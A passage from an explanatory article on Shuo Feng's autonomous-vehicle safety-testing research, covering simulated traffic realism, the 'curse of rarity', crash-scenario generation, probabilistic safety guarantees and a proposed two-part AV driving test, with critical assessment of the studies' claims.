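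A later test gave a very different result. Liu, Wang and colleagues, including Feng, tested a newer version of Autoware in simulated Mcity traffic (*Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*, 2026) and estimated 3.01 × 10⁻³ crashes per mile, about 1,000 times the human rate. The software, route and traffic model all differed from those at ACM, so the difference in results can't be attributed to any single change. It is still a good reason not to treat the 2023 track results as a measure of how safe the car was.

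The 2023 track tests also did not cover the whole driving system. Like the 2020 track tests, they did not test the car's ability to detect other vehicles. The car got its own position from high-accuracy satellite positioning and a detailed map.

In the study's experiments, Feng and colleagues varied only road geometry and the movements of other vehicles. They cite a scheme that divides driving conditions into six layers, which also include road rules, weather, digital information and temporary changes such as roadworks. They say the method could extend to conditions such as weather, given enough data.

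### How realistic is the traffic?

Feng and colleagues call their estimate unbiased because it has the same expected value as testing in the NDE. They also make the much stronger claim that NDE results can represent an AV's safety in the real world, since the NDE comes entirely from driving data. If simulated drivers make dangerous mistakes half as often as real ones, D2RL's estimate of the real-world crash rate will be wrong, even though D2RL produces it a thousand times faster than testing in the NDE.

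Some of the same researchers worked on this problem separately. *Learning naturalistic driving environment with statistical realism* (Yan, Zou and colleagues, 2023), on which Feng was the third of six authors, describes a traffic model called NeuralNDE, trained on recordings from roadside sensors at a busy two-lane roundabout in Ann Arbor. The real crash rate there was 1.21 × 10⁻⁴ per kilometer, about a hundred times the average for American drivers. In around 15,000 hours of simulated traffic, the rate was 1.25 × 10⁻⁴.

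NeuralNDE uses a transformer, the type of neural network behind large language models, and treats each vehicle somewhat like a word in a sentence. It uses the last two seconds of traffic to predict where all the vehicles will go next. The recordings contain very few crashes, so the network is unreliable in dangerous situations and would cause far too many crashes on its own. When the network predicts a collision, NeuralNDE allows it with a certain probability. Otherwise, a second network changes the vehicles' movements to avoid it.

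The simulated crash rate closely matches the real one because Yan and colleagues set that probability to make it match. They ran the simulation, multiplied the probability by the ratio of the real crash rate to the simulated one, and repeated this until the two rates agreed. They then adjusted the probability for each type of crash to match police reports. The match therefore shows that the model can fit the crash record, but not that it can predict crashes at a roundabout where nobody has counted them. The severity of crashes and the pattern of near misses are better evidence, because they also resembled the real ones even though the team did not adjust the model to match them directly.

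The *Nature* experiments used earlier traffic models, so NeuralNDE does not validate their traffic. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I*, acknowledge that driving data contain too few crashes to guarantee a realistic crash rate in simulation. They give simulated drivers a small chance of overlooking a nearby vehicle and adjust that chance to match crash statistics. This again fits the model to past crashes among human drivers. Yan and colleagues note that people may drive differently around an AV, so even a perfect model of today's traffic might not be quite the right test.

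## What has he worked on and said since returning to Tsinghua?

Since his return, Feng has kept publishing with Liu while leading his own research in Beijing. The Tsinghua papers mostly deal with problems that the earlier testing methods left open, such as surrogates that don't match the tested car. With Liu, he has also moved from measuring how often an AV crashes to training it to crash less often.

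### The curse of rarity

In their comment *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles*, Liu and Feng (2024) argue that AVs have progressed slowly because dangerous events are very rare and driving involves a huge number of variables, so most data contain almost no information about the events that matter. Progress makes this worse, because a safer car provides fewer dangerous events to learn from. Engineers often blame a "long tail" of unusual situations instead, but Liu and Feng object that people rarely define the term and that the shape of the distribution doesn't matter. Liu and Feng (2022) is a preprint of the comment.

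Their mathematical version covers deep learning in general. At each step of training, a network estimates the gradient from a batch of n examples. Let Y be the contribution of one example to the gradient, B the rare events that matter and A everything else. The rarity of B is

r = −log₁₀ P(B),

so events that make up one in a million examples have a rarity of 6. Liu and Feng compare two estimates of the gradient. One averages Y over all n examples. The other sets Y to zero for every example in A and still divides by n.

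The theorem generalizes the one behind D2RL. If the examples in A contribute nothing on average, discarding them leaves the expected value μ unchanged and never increases the variance. The stronger result again assumes that Y² has the same average in B as in all the data. For a single example, the variance after discarding A is then

P(B) × E[Y²] − μ² ≤ P(B) × (E[Y²] − μ²).

The bracket on the right is the variance with all the data, so ordinary training is at least 10ʳ times as noisy, or at least a million times at a rarity of 6.

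Liu and Feng conclude that the variance of ordinary training grows exponentially with rarity. The growth is exponential only because their measure of rarity, r, is a logarithm, so 10ʳ is 1/P(B). The theorem also establishes only the ratio of this variance to the variance after discarding A. For the ordinary variance to grow, the variance after discarding A must stay roughly constant as B becomes rarer, which Liu and Feng assert but do not prove. If the contributions in B keep their size, the variance after discarding A falls in proportion to P(B), and the ordinary variance hardly changes.

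Learning still becomes much harder in that case, because the gradient shrinks. When B becomes ten times rarer, the gradient is a tenth as large, and ordinary training needs about 100 times as many examples for the same relative precision. Training that discards A needs about ten times as many, so discarding A reduces the curse but doesn't remove it.

Liu and Feng say that neither condition has to hold exactly. The first suits testing well, since a background vehicle learning to cause crashes has little to learn from uneventful traffic. It is more doubtful for an AV learning to drive, because the car also learns from uneventful traffic how to stay in its lane and make progress. Liu and Feng leave the choice of A and B for other tasks to further research.

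Liu and Feng suggest three remedies, which developers could combine. The first is to make better use of data on rare events, as D2RL does, and to collect or generate more of it. They mention Tesla's "shadow mode", which identifies moments when the software would have driven differently from the human driver. The second is to build models that generalize and reason better. Liu and Feng hope that large language and vision-language models can supply some of the background knowledge that helps people learn to drive in less than a hundred hours, although these models also produce false information.

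The remaining remedy is to get into fewer dangerous situations, for example through defensive driving or roadside sensors that cover what the car can't see. But extra sensors add delay and complexity, which can make decisions worse. D2RL is the only one of these ideas for which Liu and Feng cite their own results, and those results concern testing.

In the comment, they wrote that no Level 4 AVs were commercially available. That is now out of date, at least for taxi services. By early 2026, Waymo had opened its robotaxis to the public in ten US cities, and Baidu's Apollo Go was operating in Wuhan and other Chinese cities, according to Liu and colleagues.

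### When the model does not match the car

To reduce the mismatch between the surrogate and the real car, Yang and colleagues start with several surrogates and adjust the weight of each. They use dense reinforcement learning to concentrate on critical moments in which the surrogates and the real car differ most. The 2020 adaptive library had a similar purpose, but the team tried it on cut-ins with only two variables, while Yang and colleagues tried their method on overtaking, which has many more.

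Another Tsinghua project tries to make simulated traffic produce particular kinds of crash without making the drivers behave absurdly. *Controllable Risk Scenario Generation from Human Crash Data for Autonomous Vehicle Testing* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) combines a model of normal traffic with a compact description of crashes. Qiujing Lu, Xuanhan Wang and Runze Yuan work in Feng's department, and their co-author Wei Lu works at DiDi.

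They describe the AV and one nearby vehicle with seven numbers, including their speeds and relative position. A neural network compresses these to five, so that frontal crashes, left sideswipes and right sideswipes form separate clusters. The normal traffic model runs until a nearby vehicle comes close enough to one of the clusters. The program then adjusts the traffic model in small steps, usually 30, so that its predictions move toward the chosen type of crash. Because the total adjustment is small, the vehicle should still move plausibly.

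Lu and colleagues compared the new method with a simpler program that always picks the predicted movement most likely to cause a collision. They ran 1,000 simulations of one-way traffic with each method. The simpler program caused collisions in 1.7%, 2.9% and 4.5% of runs, depending on the type of crash it was meant to cause. The new method caused them in 20%, 15% and 7.9% of runs.

The crashes in these experiments were synthetic, despite the paper's title. For one-way traffic, Lu and colleagues combined vehicles from highway recordings that had been in the same place at different times. For an intersection, they ran a traffic model until it produced crashes. The experiments therefore show that the method can steer traffic toward a chosen type of crash, but not that it reproduces the way people crash. The method is useful for finding faults, but because it has no importance weights, a collision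 rate of 20% can't be converted into a crash rate on the road.

### From a crash rate to a guarantee

Feng states his position most generally in *Towards provable probabilistic safety for scalable embodied AI systems* (He, Jia and colleagues, 2025). He is the corresponding author, and Liu and Yi Zhang are among the co-authors. "Embodied" AI here means AI that controls a physical machine, such as a car, a household robot or a medical device. The paper is a proposal and contains no experiments.

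He and colleagues argue that proving such a machine safe in every possible situation is impractical. Engineers should instead prove that its failure rate is below an accepted threshold θ:

E[f(s)] < θ,

where s is a scenario drawn from the real world and f(s) is 1 if the machine fails in it and 0 otherwise. For aircraft, they cite a threshold of 10⁻⁹ per flight hour. For AVs, they cite 5 × 10⁻⁷ "per population", a risk that half the respondents in a survey would accept. That is not a rate per mile, so it can't be compared directly with the results of Feng's tests.

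A simulated test gives only an estimate of the failure rate. To claim that the true rate is below θ, a tester has to allow for three sources of error:

measured rate + Δ(sampling) + Δ(environment) + Δ(behavior) < θ.

The sampling error comes from running a limited number of tests, the environment error from differences between simulated and real conditions, and the behavior error from the machine acting differently in the test than in use. He and colleagues suggest using formal methods to prove some scenarios safe, so that testers need statistics only for the rest.

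In this formula, D2RL reduces only the sampling error for a given amount of testing, not the environment or behavior error. Unrealistic traffic is part of the environment error, and the track tests that bypassed the car's cameras have a behavior error of unknown size.

The environment error is probably the hardest to bound. The simplest method He and colleagues mention uses the largest gap between the simulated and real distributions, regardless of which scenarios are dangerous. If θ is one in ten million, this method works only if the distributions differ by less than one in ten million in total. None of the checks Feng's team has made on its simulated traffic is nearly that precise. He and colleagues call for tighter bounds but do not provide one. Even the sampling error can be bounded only at a chosen level of confidence, so "provable" here means a statistical guarantee.

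### Training on near misses

When developers try to fix a dangerous fault in an AV by training the network on variations of it, the fault often returns later in another form or new ones appear. Liu calls this the "seesaw problem". In Michigan Engineering's *Self-driving cars*, an account of a 2026 study in *Nature Communications*, Liu says that training works better when the data include near misses as well as crashes. A near miss gives the network an example of how to get out of danger.

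In simulation, near misses were also about a thousand times as common as crashes. In the 2024 theorem's terms, including them lowers the rarity of the useful data by about 3.

Michigan Engineering mentions researchers from Tsinghua but does not name Feng or give the paper's title. The study is almost certainly "Breaking through safety performance stagnation in autonomous vehicles with dense learning", published in the same journal in 2026. Guan and Li (2026) cite Feng as its first author in *Recoverability policy editing for closed-loop safety in autonomous driving*. *Self-Aware Active Learning Enables Continual Improvement in Autonomous Driving* (2026) also cites it with Feng listed first, followed by H. Zhu and H. Sun, whose names match two of the Michigan researchers in the university's account. Liu's laboratory had released the code by July 2024 (*Software for "Breaking through safety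 performance stagnation in autonomous vehicles"*, 2024).

The main result is a 90% improvement in the vehicle's "safety performance" in tests at Mcity, though a photo caption in the Michigan Engineering article gives the figure as "up to 90%". Michigan Engineering does not explain whether this means 90% fewer crashes, fewer failed tests or something else, or give the vehicle's original crash rate. If a car crashed 1,000 times as often as human drivers, a 90% reduction would still leave it crashing 100 times as often.

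Guan and Li, who work in a different Tsinghua department, see a weakness in training on dangerous scenarios in general. These scenarios include moments the original software could have handled and others when nothing could have saved the car, and retraining on them can change how the car drives in other situations. Guan and Li leave the original network alone and add a correction that switches on only when the car is heading for danger but can still recover. In simulated city driving, this reduced safety incidents by 48%. The two studies used different vehicles and tests, so the lower percentage does not mean this method is worse.

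### A driving test for AVs

Feng also co-authored the behavioral safety study that found an Autoware car crashed about 1,000 times as often as human drivers. The first version, which Liu and colleagues posted in May 2025, lists him only at UMTRI, but the 2026 version gives his Tsinghua address. He is seventh of its nine authors and Liu is the corresponding author, so it is mainly a Michigan project that builds on methods Feng helped develop.

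Liu and colleagues propose that an independent body test AVs in two parts. The Behavioral Competency Test resembles a human driving test and covers 14 skills, such as responding to a cut-in or turning right. For cut-ins, the team calculated how hard the AV would have to brake to avoid a collision, then compared this with how hard people braked in 11,701 recorded cut-ins. The most difficult cases require harder braking than 99% of those drivers used, but no case requires more than a person did in the recordings. The AV attempts each case three times. It fails a skill if it collides even once, and it fails the whole test if it fails any skill.

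The Driving Intelligence Test estimates a crash rate over whole trips, using the importance sampling that Feng and Liu developed. It can also reveal faults that nobody thought to test for. In the simulation of Mcity, for example, the Autoware car stopped unexpectedly at certain roundabouts, and Autoware's developers fixed the problem after hearing about it.

Liu and colleagues report that the car passed only six of the 14 skills. It collided in 79% of tests in which a person crossed outside a crosswalk and in 71% of those in which an oncoming vehicle strayed into its lane. It also failed the unprotected left turn, but collided in only 2.6% of those tests, so a simple pass or fail hides large differences. Where it passed, it was often too cautious; for example, it overreacted to about four in five cut-ins. A Tesla Model 3 with version 12.5.5 of Full Self-Driving passed both skills that the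 team tried on the real track, but that test was too small to show much about the car.

To explain why they test ordinary skills, Liu and colleagues cite a finding that more than 90% of AV crashes happen without unusual road conditions or dangerous behavior beforehand. This is a good reason to test AVs in ordinary situations as well as strange ones. Most driving is ordinary, though, so the finding doesn't show that ordinary situations are riskier per mile. It is also consistent with the curse of rarity, since a car can fail very rarely in an ordinary situation.

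### What Feng expects from AI testing

When the *Nature* paper came out, Feng told Tsinghua University that its method used AI to validate AI, and called it "essentially AI against AI". That fairly describes how the simulated traffic challenges the car, but the network doesn't assess whether the car is safe.

In a statement from Michigan Engineering (2023), he said dense reinforcement learning could also help validate autonomous systems in medical robotics and aerospace. The experiments in his main papers are all on road vehicles. To test a surgical robot in the same way, researchers would need data equivalent to naturalistic driving data, realistically recording how often patients, staff and equipment do something unexpected.

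According to the same statement, quoted in DBusiness' *U-M Taps AI to Make Autonomous Vehicle Testing 99% More Efficient*, the method also "opens the door for accelerated training of safety-critical autonomous systems". Feng's idea was that testing and training could speed each other up. The near-miss study is the best evidence for this so far. However, a car trained in a simulator might learn the habits of its simulated drivers, and a test in the same simulator would then make the car look safer than it is.

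Feng told Tsinghua University that this kind of research would be critical for manufacturers, governments and third parties such as insurers, "who will ultimately decide whether AVs are ready for large-scale deployment". He added that customers would also need more confidence in the cars. Liu and colleagues cite a survey in which only 13% of US drivers said they would trust riding in an AV. The two-part driving test is an attempt to provide evidence of whether the cars are ready, but Liu and colleagues write that no systematic independent testing program for AVs exists yet.
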